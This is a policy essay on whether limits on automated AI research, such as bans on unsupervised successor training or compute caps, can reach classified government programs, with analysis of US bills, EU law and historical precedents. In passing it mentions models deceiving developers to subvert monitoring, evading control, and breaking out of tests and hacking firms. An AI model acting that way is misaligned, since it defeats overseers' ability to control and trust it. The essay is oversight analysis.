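# Extending limits on AI research to classified government programs

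## Classified programs and limits on AI research

A research limit is a rule that forbids, caps or requires approval for some kind of AI research. Most of the limits now under discussion concern automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that produce better AI systems, and nearly all of them address companies. Governments can also train AI models, including inside classified programs. Only people with a security clearance and an official reason may lawfully know what such a program does, or sometimes that it exists. Whether a limit can work there depends on whom the state lets in and what those people may do. States have faced a similar problem for decades with nuclear weapons and espionage. They have tried statutes, legislative committees, inspectors general, boards with cleared members, advance approval and international agreements, and the American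 record of these efforts is the most public.

### Automated research and the proposed limits

Making a new AI model takes a long series of decisions. Someone proposes a change to the training method, codes it, tests it on a small model and uses the results to decide whether to include it in the training run, the large computation that produces the finished model. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) can take over any of these steps. The research is partly automated if people still choose the experiments and read the results, but if agents do all of it, one model is in effect training its successor.

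Two worries about AI research apply no matter who owns the data center. First, each generation of models may be better at research than the last, so capabilities could increase faster than anyone can test them. Second, a model that has picked up an unintended goal would help shape the next model after people have stopped reading the work closely.

The proposed limits differ in the evidence needed to enforce them. Enforcing a ban on fully automated training of successor models requires records of who made which decisions. It also requires a standard for meaningful human control, because an engineer who approves four hundred agent-written changes in an afternoon is involved but has little control over them.

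A cap on computing is easier to check. The usual estimate for the main phase of training a language model is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. An inspector who knows neither N nor D can still estimate C from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. But better methods extract more capability from the same computing, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. A cap on the growth of capabilities avoids this problem, but only if someone other than the developer runs the tests. A rule can also require a named person or body to approve a run before it starts or before it passes some stage, though the rule's effectiveness depends on how much the approver knows and how free they are to refuse.

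A regulator can demand a company's logs, chip counts and test results. In a classified program all of those may be secrets.

### How secrecy works in practice

American classification rests mainly on Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to the damage that disclosure could do. A clearance means that the government has investigated a person's background and decided to trust them with material up to a given level. To see particular material, the holder also needs a "need to know", which is a decision within the executive branch that the person requires that information for official work. The office that an auditor wants to examine can therefore refuse access even if the auditor has a Top Secret clearance.

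A special access program limits access to a list of named people and sets stricter handling rules than the classification level alone would require. Intelligence agencies call theirs controlled access programs. Officials may decline to confirm that some of these programs exist. For the most closely held defense programs, the secretary of defense can waive the normal reports to Congress, so that only a few senior legislators hear of them.

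Congress has tried to ensure that someone outside the executive branch always knows about classified programs. A 2022 provision of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, covers special access programs that older reporting laws had missed, including any that an agency sets up at the president's direction. An agency must notify the Senate majority and minority leaders, the speaker of the House and the House minority leader at least 30 days before starting such a program. It may not spend money on the program until the agency head has briefed them. The leaders then receive a report each February that briefly describes the program and gives its costs and projected costs. Separate reporting laws cover defense, nuclear weapons and intelligence programs.

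The provision gives the four leaders notice and time but no vote. It defines a new program as one that no earlier notice has covered, so on a plain reading, an agency could begin training an AI model within an already reported program without restarting the 30-day period.

### What is public about governments training models

Most of the public evidence shows American agencies buying AI from companies. On May 1, 2026, the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements to allow AI from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and other companies on its classified networks (Setty 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). That August, Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told an audience that the agency wants "access to all the models". He did not say which ones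 it already uses, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

In the spring of 2026, the spy agencies lacked enough chips even to run the AI models they bought. Officials told the New York Times about a secret $9 billion request for chips, in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Congress had not yet approved the money, and even after it did, the new data centers would take considerable time to build. Agencies this short of chips were probably not training a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, on the same networks. However, chip shortages are temporary, and the officials did not discuss the Energy Department's computers.

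In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump told security agencies to rely first on commercial or open-source AI, but allowed them to "develop AI technologies internally" where security or mission needs rule that out. This permission does not establish that any agency has done so. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security AI computing centers and a classified annex. The public text requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable" but does not limit the use of AI agents to do the research, though the annex may.

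A Pentagon plan from earlier that year comes closer to secret training. *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, on the legal research site beSpacific, quoted an MIT Technology Review report that defense officials were discussing secure data centers where AI companies would train military versions of their models. Each center would pair a copy of a company's model with classified material such as surveillance reports. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearances. Officials wanted a trial on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, in The Decoder, described the plan as the first known sign that makers of language models might train on classified data. However, the plan starts from finished commercial models,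 and neither account suggests that agents would direct the training.

The government's largest open effort is the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI that the Energy Department has led since November 2025. The department's 17 national laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons. The program's founding order aims "to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents to test new hypotheses", as quoted in public notes by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer. A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many tasks. Most of the work so far builds on company products. The laboratories tune companies' frontier models, train specialist models for fields such as chemistry, and build agents "atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to the department's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team*.

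Two Genesis projects go further. *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), an announcement carried by insideHPC, describes one as a consortium of laboratories that will "build and deploy self-improving AI models". That phrase could describe a model that engineers retrain as new laboratory data arrive, or one that redesigns its own training. The first is more likely, because the stated purpose is science, engineering and energy. The other project is Genesis-Science-1, a general scientific model that the Department of Energy is developing very openly with the company Arcee (Department of Energy, 2026). It will have open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. On its project page (2026), the department invites outsiders to supply data for every stage from the first training on raw text to the final tuning, and promises contributors early access for evaluation and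 credit in a technical report.

The scale of the Genesis Mission is harder to judge. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects in the first year, but Lockwood found that some of the funding predates the mission and concluded that the department was relabeling existing money. The hardware plans are better evidence of scale. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to host Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips. The laboratory's computing center, ALCF, described the machine in *Genesis Mission* (2026) as still in the early stages of development.

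Public bodies elsewhere have also trained large models in the open. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released the Falcon models in 2023, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025. None of this evidence shows a government secretly training a frontier model or a government agency handing the training of a successor to AI agents. A successful secret program would leave little trace in press releases, so this absence is only weak evidence that no such program exists. The American evidence does show the elements of such a program coming together: permission to develop models internally, plans for secure computing centers, and laboratories that do both open science and weapons work. The June memorandum also directs the energy secretary to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security.

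### Why limits might have to cover states

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a broad case for binding governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025. In the past, anyone seizing power has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI, or with AI systems loyal to one person, could do without most of them. Heads of state are among the people in a position to try this, so safeguards that bind only companies would leave out some of the most likely offenders. A later Forethought essay, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, argues that the friction of a large bureaucracy has restrained governments and that AI could remove it. It recommends that legislatures set the rules for buying and using AI in government, especially in the military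 and other sensitive areas.

These arguments are mostly about what officials might do with a finished model. The case for limiting the research itself is simpler, because if a model that trains its successor unsupervised is dangerous in a company's data center, it is also dangerous in the army's. Exempting government programs would also give companies a reason to move their riskiest work into government buildings, and the Pentagon already hopes to have companies train models there.

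Current oversight of frontier models is mostly government oversight of companies. A June 2026 executive order lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release, and it forbids turning this into a licensing system, Defense One reported. The NSA uses a classified test to decide which models qualify, and it might not tell the developer the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This arrangement does not let anyone outside the executive branch see a model that an agency trains for itself.

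The White House argues against slowing down on the grounds that rivals are building military AI with little regard for oversight, and that the armed forces already answer to elected leaders through "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". The point about rivals is a reasonable objection to a limit that one country adopts alone. It is a much weaker objection to letting a few people with security clearances check whether an agency follows a limit the country has already adopted, since those checks need not reveal anything to rivals. The chain of command does little to enforce the limit if the order to break it comes from the top.

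### A reference case and five questions

The mechanisms can be compared using one hypothetical case, in which a US defense agency holds a frontier model at a classified data center and lets AI agents train its successor. The agents choose the experiments, write the code and judge the results, and nobody reviews their decisions individually. The training run uses 10^27 operations over 90 days.

By the formula above, 10^27 operations would train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on about 83 trillion tokens. That total is ten times the threshold at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations a second, and so a machine of very roughly Solstice's announced size. This example is hypothetical, but the government has already ordered this kind of hardware for open science.

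Five questions decide whether an overseer could hold such a program to a research limit:

1. Does the overseer learn that the program exists?
2. Can the overseer see inside it?
3. Can the overseer understand what is there?
4. Can the overseer stop it?
5. Is the overseer safe from dismissal by the people under oversight?

A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. For example, a legislator might receive a proper notice of a new special access program that describes an advanced analysis tool and gives its cost. The legislator would then know that the program exists, but not that agents were running the research. Timing also matters, because a 90-day run that began in March would end about eight months before the next February report.

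Inspecting classified programs requires a right of access that classification cannot block. The Pentagon has granted such a right to some of its own officials. A 2017 directive gives its senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to intelligence programs, including special access programs, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *DoD* (2017). On paper, that is about as strong as access gets, though FAS added that outsiders could not tell how well the system worked. Because the directive covers intelligence activities, an agency could also argue that training an AI model is research and falls outside it.

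An overseer with full access may still not understand the material. In ninety days, AI agents could produce more code and experimental records than a small staff could read in years, and the staff would need to know which of thousands of changes mattered. The overseer would naturally turn to the agencies for help. Under NSPM-11, the defense secretary, the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence draw up the standard methods for testing national security AI. An overseer who used those methods would be relying on the agencies under review to decide what to look for.

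Officials who oversee a program may still lack the power to stop it. Even if the four congressional leaders fully understand a notice, they cannot block the program on their own. They would have to persuade Congress to cut off its money, which is hard when most members may not know what the money is for. The Pentagon's oversight official can examine programs and report to superiors, but only those superiors can halt a program, and they may have approved it.

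The same official also works for the department under oversight. The 2017 directive forbids retaliation against staff who report questionable intelligence activities, but the department issued it and its leaders can rewrite it. Congressional leaders don't have this problem because no agency can fire them, but they have little time to read training logs.

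## Whether AI laws and bills cover government developers

No one can hold an agency to a research limit unless a law applies that limit to the agency. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, though members were circulating several serious bills. California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws. Europe had the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI. Most of these texts place their duties on companies, and the European ones that cover public bodies make exceptions for defense.

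In the reference case, a defense agency's AI agents train a successor model in secret. The clause that leaves the agency uncovered differs from one law or bill to another, and each clause would need to be amended separately.

### The July FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July version shows most clearly how a bill can fail to cover a government developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

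| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | An entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report when deploying a model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a risk framework; register; hire a yearly auditor; summarize the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
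| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give a licensed outside verifier unredacted access; the verifier reports at least every six months |

None of these duties limits research. A company could let agents train a successor unsupervised as long as it filed its reports. The bill's power to stop research is in a separate section, which lets the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That power covers all three tiers.

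The reference run uses ten times the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. But a frontier model must also be a "foundation model", which the bill defines as a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The agency would argue that a model on a classified network is neither made available nor used in such commerce. A regulator could reply that the chips and electricity came from other states, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Jones v. United States* (2000). The court held that a private house with an out-of-state mortgage, insurer and gas supply was not "used in" commerce, because those words require active commercial use. The agency has the stronger argument, and if it wins, nothing else in the bill applies to its model.

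The definition of a developer raises the same difficulty. "Entity" is broad enough to include an agency, and an agency that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips takes part in commerce. A court might therefore find that the agency operates in commerce but that its model does not.

If the agency lost on both points and became a frontier developer, it would still not have to report publicly on the model, because "deploy" means making a model available in commerce to a third party, and the agency keeps the model to itself. But it would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security within three days, which would be a serious obligation for a secret program. These incidents include a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, where the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

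The duties that concern internal research begin one tier higher, where a developer has to meet both a spending test and a revenue test. The agency could easily meet the spending test, because a machine with 100,000 advanced chips costs billions of dollars. But money that Congress appropriates is not revenue in the ordinary sense, so an agency could spend $10 billion on AI and stay in the lowest tier. Some defense bodies do charge other offices for services, and a determined regulator might count those charges as revenue.

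The sponsors included the money tests to spare smaller companies, a reason unrelated to governments. Rep. Obernolte's office said in a statement that tying coverage to AI investment "allows smaller innovators to spend their time building new technologies". Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill targeted "the handful of companies" at the front of the field. A defense agency with a 100,000-chip data center is not a small innovator, so the bill could drop the revenue test for agencies without hurting the firms it protects.

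The more serious exclusion is in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The term otherwise covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

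An emergency order requires a catastrophic risk, so the exclusion shields any lawful federal training run from such an order. The exclusion is also circular, because the bill does not forbid unsupervised training, so an agency that trains a model this way acts lawfully and the resulting risk does not count. A regulator might argue that the exclusion covers what officials do and not what an escaped model does. That is a fair reading of the purpose, but the words cover risk "from" a lawful activity, and the escape would follow from the training. The protection would lapse if the program were illegal, for instance because the agency had skipped the 30-day notice to congressional leaders, but the commerce secretary would first have to find that out.

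The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the exclusion without giving a reason. The most likely purpose is to avoid treating a company as a source of catastrophic risk just because the armed forces lawfully use its model in a cyberattack or a weapons program. That purpose concerns the government's use of a finished model, so a narrower clause could serve it.

### Contractors

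A company that trains the successor on the agency's behalf has a much weaker claim to be outside the bill. It operates in commerce, and selling a model to a federal buyer still counts as a sale. A leading AI company would also meet both of the bill's financial tests. On a plain reading, it would have to register, hire an auditor and summarize the risks of its work, including its classified work.

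A company that deploys a model under national security confidentiality can postpone the public report if it gives the report to the under secretary by the time of deployment. An official outside the Defense Department would then know about the model. However, "deploy" does not include giving a model to someone mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore hand its model to an agency whose agents would train the successor, without having to file a deployment report on the handover.

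Secrecy would also limit the verifiers. At the highest tier, a company must show its verifier unredacted records, and it may impose security restrictions only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. For ordinary auditors, one tier down, the permitted reasons for restrictions also include national security. A verifier would still need a clearance and a need-to-know decision to enter a classified data center, and the audit and verification sections provide for neither. Those sections require the verifier to describe any material limit on its access. The under secretary could learn from that description that part of a company's work was closed to inspection, but not what that part was.

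Emergency orders bind the developer and any other "person" who knowingly acts in concert with it, and by default they also cover models made by modifying the one named in the order. However, an order against a company's model may not bind an agency that is retraining it, because courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019).

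The contractor could also invoke the exclusion for lawful federal activity, because that exclusion depends on the activity, not on who carries it out. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which shields military contractors from some lawsuits over government-approved designs. So the contractor would probably have to file reports, but the commerce secretary would struggle to stop the work.

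The Office of Rep. Trahan described the emergency section as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill covered agencies, under that rule only the commerce secretary could use those grounds against the defense secretary, and the same president can dismiss either of them.

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Extending it to government agencies would therefore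 give an overseer evaluation results, but no standing rule to enforce against automated research.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would do little in the reference case, because the agency never releases its model. Adding agencies to the list of developers would not help either, unless the act required approval before training or internal use.

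The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a true research limit. It would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Hashim and colleagues reported that CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

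An oversight order would forbid what the agency in the reference case is doing, since nobody there reviews the agents' decisions individually. A limit on inputs could rule out its run of 10^27 operations. But Hashim and colleagues describe both as powers over companies. If the finished bill covers only developers tied to commerce, as the July FRONTIER Act does, a company would have to keep people in charge of its research, while an agency could run the same experiments without them.

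The sponsors' case for the bill is also about companies. When they released an outline in November, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that "no industry gets to police itself", and pointed to models that had broken out of tests and hacked other firms. Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (both quoted in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Outside groups have also focused on companies. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups listed their minimum demands for an AI law. They wanted Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies", to set binding standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. None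 of the demands concerned developers inside the government.

The underlying argument is that a developer should not write or grade its own safety rules. This applies equally to government agencies, and the security agencies currently write their own tests for national security AI.

The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside verification organizations. The SAFE approach would adapt well to classified work because the government can clear its own employees for a classified data center more easily than a private auditor's staff. A cleared CAISI team could do the same job at an agency if the law gave it a right of entry. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and an agency could complete six consecutive 90-day runs in that time.

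A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models. As the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, the bill is about this activity regardless of who carries it out, which is a better starting point than defining coverage by company. But CAISI would need access to secret work to track it, and an agency doing such work has no reason to volunteer that access.

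Congress has also considered bills on the military's use of AI. In June, the Miami Herald's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* covered one on lethal strikes. But rules for using weapons do not govern the training of models.

### A bill that makes a spy agency the tester

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, avoided several of these gaps in the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). His definition of a frontier model has no computing threshold, no revenue test and no mention of commerce. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The model in the reference case would almost certainly meet this definition.

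At least 21 days before introducing such a model into interstate or foreign commerce, its "provider" must give the NSA's AI security center access to it, including the weights (the numbers set by training). A company that misses the deadline has seven days to correct the problem, then faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The deadline does not apply to an agency that keeps its model out of commerce. If the NSA were the developer, the rule would require it to give its own staff access to the model.

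The U.S. Senate text would also create an AI risk board in the Commerce Department. Its members would come from inside and outside government, and the NSA's director would choose at least one. The commerce secretary would sponsor members for Top Secret clearances, but each agency could still deny a member any specific piece of classified information. The board would design evaluations and best practices, but the bill gives it no right to inspect programs. The bill explicitly includes government developers in one place, a system through which public sector organizations may voluntarily report AI incidents.

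Warner's bill treats the government as the party that needs protection from dangerous models, so giving the NSA early access to them makes sense. The bill would not give anyone outside the security agencies a way to learn what those agencies were building.

### State law and Europe

The exclusion for lawful federal activity appeared in state law before it appeared in the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses nearly the same words in its definition of catastrophic risk. Its duties apply to a "person" who trains a frontier model, with the heavier ones reserved for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, circulated in June as the Great American AI Act, followed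 the state definitions closely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California had little choice but to exclude the federal government from its law. Under a doctrine that goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a state may not regulate federal operations unless Congress consents. Congress does not face this restriction because it creates and funds federal agencies, although its power over the president has limits. The bill in Congress seems to have taken the exclusion from California's law without needing it.

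The June draft did call for accountability when agencies adopt AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But an agency adopts AI by buying or using a product, which is different from training a model in secret.

The EU AI Act bases its exclusion on a system's purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exclusion covers contractors as well as ministries. If the police later adopt a military system, it comes back under the act because its use is no longer exclusively for those purposes. The act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest generally start at 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the reference run. These duties apply only once a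 developer places a model on the market, so they don't cover a defense ministry that trains a model for itself.

The EU's drafters gave two reasons in the act's preamble for exempting military and national security AI. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the drafters considered public international law a better framework for military AI. The first reason limits what the EU may regulate, but France or Germany could still pass laws binding its own defense ministry. The second applies more to using AI in war than to developing it, because the law of armed conflict has little to do with how an army trains a model in peacetime.

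The Council of Europe is a separate organization of 46 states, and its 2024 convention on AI starts from the opposite end. Article 3 applies the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them, which would include both the agency and its contractor. It then adds exceptions that would release them again:

- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided that they respect international law and democratic institutions.
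- Research on systems not yet available for use falls outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- National defense falls outside altogether.

The defense exception comes from the Council's 1949 founding statute, which excludes defense from the Council's work. The national security exception is optional, so a state could apply the convention to its intelligence services.

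### Wording that would cover a government developer

Adding the word "agency" to a definition would leave most of these gaps open. A US bill could close them with a section along these lines:

> (a) "Frontier developer" includes any department, agency, military service or national laboratory of the United States, and any person acting for one, that trains a frontier model or directs its training. (b) For these developers, "frontier model" means any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not anyone uses it in commerce. No revenue test applies. (c) Duties begin before a training run starts, and before a model begins choosing or judging experiments on its successors. (d) "Catastrophic risk" includes risk from training a model and from a model evading control, but not risk from the lawful use of a finished model in a military, intelligence or law enforcement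 operation. (e) A developer may file classified reports with cleared recipients, but may not withhold a report because the recipient lacks a need to know.

This would bring the reference case under whatever limits the rest of the bill contained. Adding it to the SAFE draft would subject the agency to orders on human oversight, while adding it to the revised FRONTIER Act would mainly lead to reports and evaluations.

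Paragraph (a) would lose the most votes. The July FRONTIER Act directs its reports on the verification market to the two commerce committees. If a bill also regulates the armed forces and spy agencies, the armed services and intelligence committees can claim jurisdiction over part of it, and any of them can delay it. The existing coalition is already fragile. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan's revised bill keeps stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer, who would have to defend new rules for the military as well as for companies. The president could also veto the bill, and the White House has argued that rivals will not slow down for oversight.

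Paragraph (b) would reveal little secret information if the registry for agencies were classified. The July bill requires a public list of registered developers, and naming an unacknowledged program on that list would reveal that the program exists. Dropping the revenue test would not burden small laboratories, since very few can afford 10^26 operations.

The earlier trigger in (c) would reveal more, because a notice filed before training shows roughly how much computing power an agency has and when it expects a new model. A foreign intelligence service would value both facts. A notice filed after training would be safer to handle but would come too late to prevent anything. The best compromise is probably an early notice that few people can read, listing the planned number of operations and the research decisions the agents will make.

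Agencies would fight hardest over (d), because the line between using a model and training it is blurring. A cyber defense model that retrains itself each night on the day's attacks is being used and trained at the same time. An agency could call a large training run an operational update, so the bill would need a computing limit above which any update counts as training. Commanders could fairly object that a limit set too low might delay urgent work during a war.

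Paragraph (e) adds people to access lists, and every added person is a possible leak. Congress could keep the number of added people close to zero by amending the 2022 rule that gives four congressional leaders notice of new special access programs. The amendment would require the notice to include the planned computing and the agents' role. It would also treat any training run above 10^26 operations as a new program, so that a run inside an already reported program would require notice too. This version would add no new readers, but it would also give no one new power to refuse a program.

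Limiting agencies separately from companies would also lose fewer votes. Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, and the armed services committees that write it already handle classified annexes. A short amendment to that bill would not have to wait for agreement on state law or company liability. Part of Warner's bill takes a related route by amending an earlier intelligence authorization act. The drawback of moving separately is that companies and agencies could end up under different limits, with the committees that fund the agencies controlling the agencies' version.

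## Laws that bind secret agencies, and their exemptions

A law covering government AI developers would have several precedents. Congress has restricted wiretapping by the NSA, interrogation by the CIA and waste disposal at a secret air base. All three sets of rules eventually changed what the agencies did, but officials got around parts of them for years, mostly through legal opinions and secrecy claims that outsiders could not test.

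### The 1978 surveillance law

In the mid-1970s, Senate investigators revealed that the NSA and its predecessors had collected Americans' international telegrams for about thirty years. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally required agencies to get a court order before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap laws became the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. An official who intentionally wiretapped without statutory authority committed a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

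Congress also tried to rule out the argument that a president could ignore the law in wartime. FISA repealed a provision of a 1968 wiretap law that disclaimed any intention to limit the president's constitutional power to collect foreign intelligence. It still allowed surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war, which would give the president time to ask Congress for different rules.

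On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders. The program also collected telephone and internet records in bulk. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, at first wrote the legal opinions supporting the program alone. Yoo argued that FISA did not clearly restrict the president's national security powers and would be unconstitutional if it did. He did not address FISA's 15-day war clause, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

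FISA began to affect the program when other government lawyers joined the small group who knew about it. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in late 2003, could not find a legal basis for part of it. Bush renewed that part anyway in March 2004, then changed course when Goldsmith, the acting attorney general and the FBI director prepared to resign. By then the program had run for 29 months, long enough for the agency in the reference case to finish nine 90-day training runs.

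The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. The Justice Department then argued that Congress had permitted it by authorizing force against those responsible for the attacks. The argument was weak because that authorization did not mention surveillance, while FISA explicitly dealt with surveillance in wartime. In 2008 Congress amended FISA so that only an express provision in a later statute could create another exception. It also gave immunity from lawsuits to phone companies that had helped the NSA. The Justice Department investigated the leak to the press but charged nobody with running the program.

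A research limit could include the 2008 wording from the start. It should also state that it applies in wartime. Otherwise, a president's lawyers might read an authorization of force as permission to train any model that would help win the war.

### Interrogation limits

The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 limited interrogators in Defense Department facilities to the techniques listed in the Army's field manual. It also banned "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment by any US agency anywhere in the world. Vice President Dick Cheney had asked for an exemption for the CIA, but the act's sponsor, Senator John McCain, refused.

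The CIA did not need a formal exemption. At its own sites it had to obey only the second limit, which depended on what "cruel, inhuman or degrading" meant. In a secret 2007 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the agency could still slap detainees and keep them awake for up to 96 hours. When Bush signed the act, he had also issued a statement reserving the right to interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief.

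In 2008 President Bush vetoed a bill that would have applied the Army's interrogation field manual to the CIA. President Obama applied the manual to the agency by executive order in 2009, but a successor could have revoked the order. After the Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its study of CIA interrogation, Congress put the rule into the defense authorization act for 2016. The act limits every agency to the manual's techniques when interrogating detainees in armed conflicts, with an exception for law enforcement. The president cannot waive this rule. The manual may not allow force or threats of force, and the Pentagon must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.

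The closed list left much less room for a secret legal opinion than the general standard did. The proposed AI rules rely on a general standard, "meaningful human oversight," and an agency's lawyers could decide that one engineer approving four hundred changes in an afternoon met it. A closed list could let AI agents write code and run experiments that a named person had chosen, and require outside approval for anything else. Someone would have to update the list often as research methods changed, but publishing it would reveal almost nothing about any particular program.

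### Hazardous waste at Area 51

The main US law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, applies to federal facilities as it does to anyone else. Agencies must list the sites where they keep hazardous waste, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must inspect them, and the public may read the results. The president may exempt a facility from a requirement if doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States".

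Former workers at the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, tried to use this law in the 1990s. They and their families alleged that the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They blamed the smoke for cancers, rashes and breathing problems, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Poisoning case dismissal compelled state secrets privilege*. In separate suits, they accused the Air Force of breaking the law and the EPA of failing to enforce it.

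The suit against the EPA produced results, which Judge Pamela Rymer described in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the appeals court's ruling on both cases. After the workers sued, EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995. The EPA gave its report to Nevada officials who had the right clearances and signed an agreement with the Air Force on future compliance. The trial judge then ruled that the act had no exception for classified information, so the reports had to be public unless the president granted an exemption.

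President Clinton granted an exemption on September 29, 1995. It covered only requirements to disclose classified information to unauthorized people, so the duties to list the waste and allow inspections stayed in force. By contrast, President Carter had exempted Fort Allen, in Puerto Rico, from the whole act in 1980.

The workers gained little from their lawsuits. The appeals court held that most of the case against the EPA was moot because the agency had done its inspection, and it upheld the dismissal of the case against the Air Force on secrecy grounds. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *High Court won't review state secrets privilege Area 51 case*.

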